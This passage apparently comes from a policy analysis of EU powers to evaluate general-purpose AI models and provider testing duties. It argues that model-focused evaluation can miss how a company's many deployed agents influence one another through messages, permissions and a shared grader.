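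*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and permission to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model. This access could let evaluators force actions and run replays. The Commission could probably also run many copies of a model together when investigating systemic risks, but neither Article 92 nor the regulation's rules on evaluations requires it to do so.

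Providers of the most advanced models have their own testing duties. These include evaluating models to identify and reduce systemic risks, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how providers can meet these duties. It applies to providers of models and "not AI systems".

This focus on models leaves a gap for deployed populations. If the company with 2,000 agents in the worked example bought access to a model instead of training one, the Illinois audit requirement would not apply to the company, and the European evaluation power would concern the model it uses. The evaluation could omit the messages, permissions and shared grader that determine how the company's agents influence one another.
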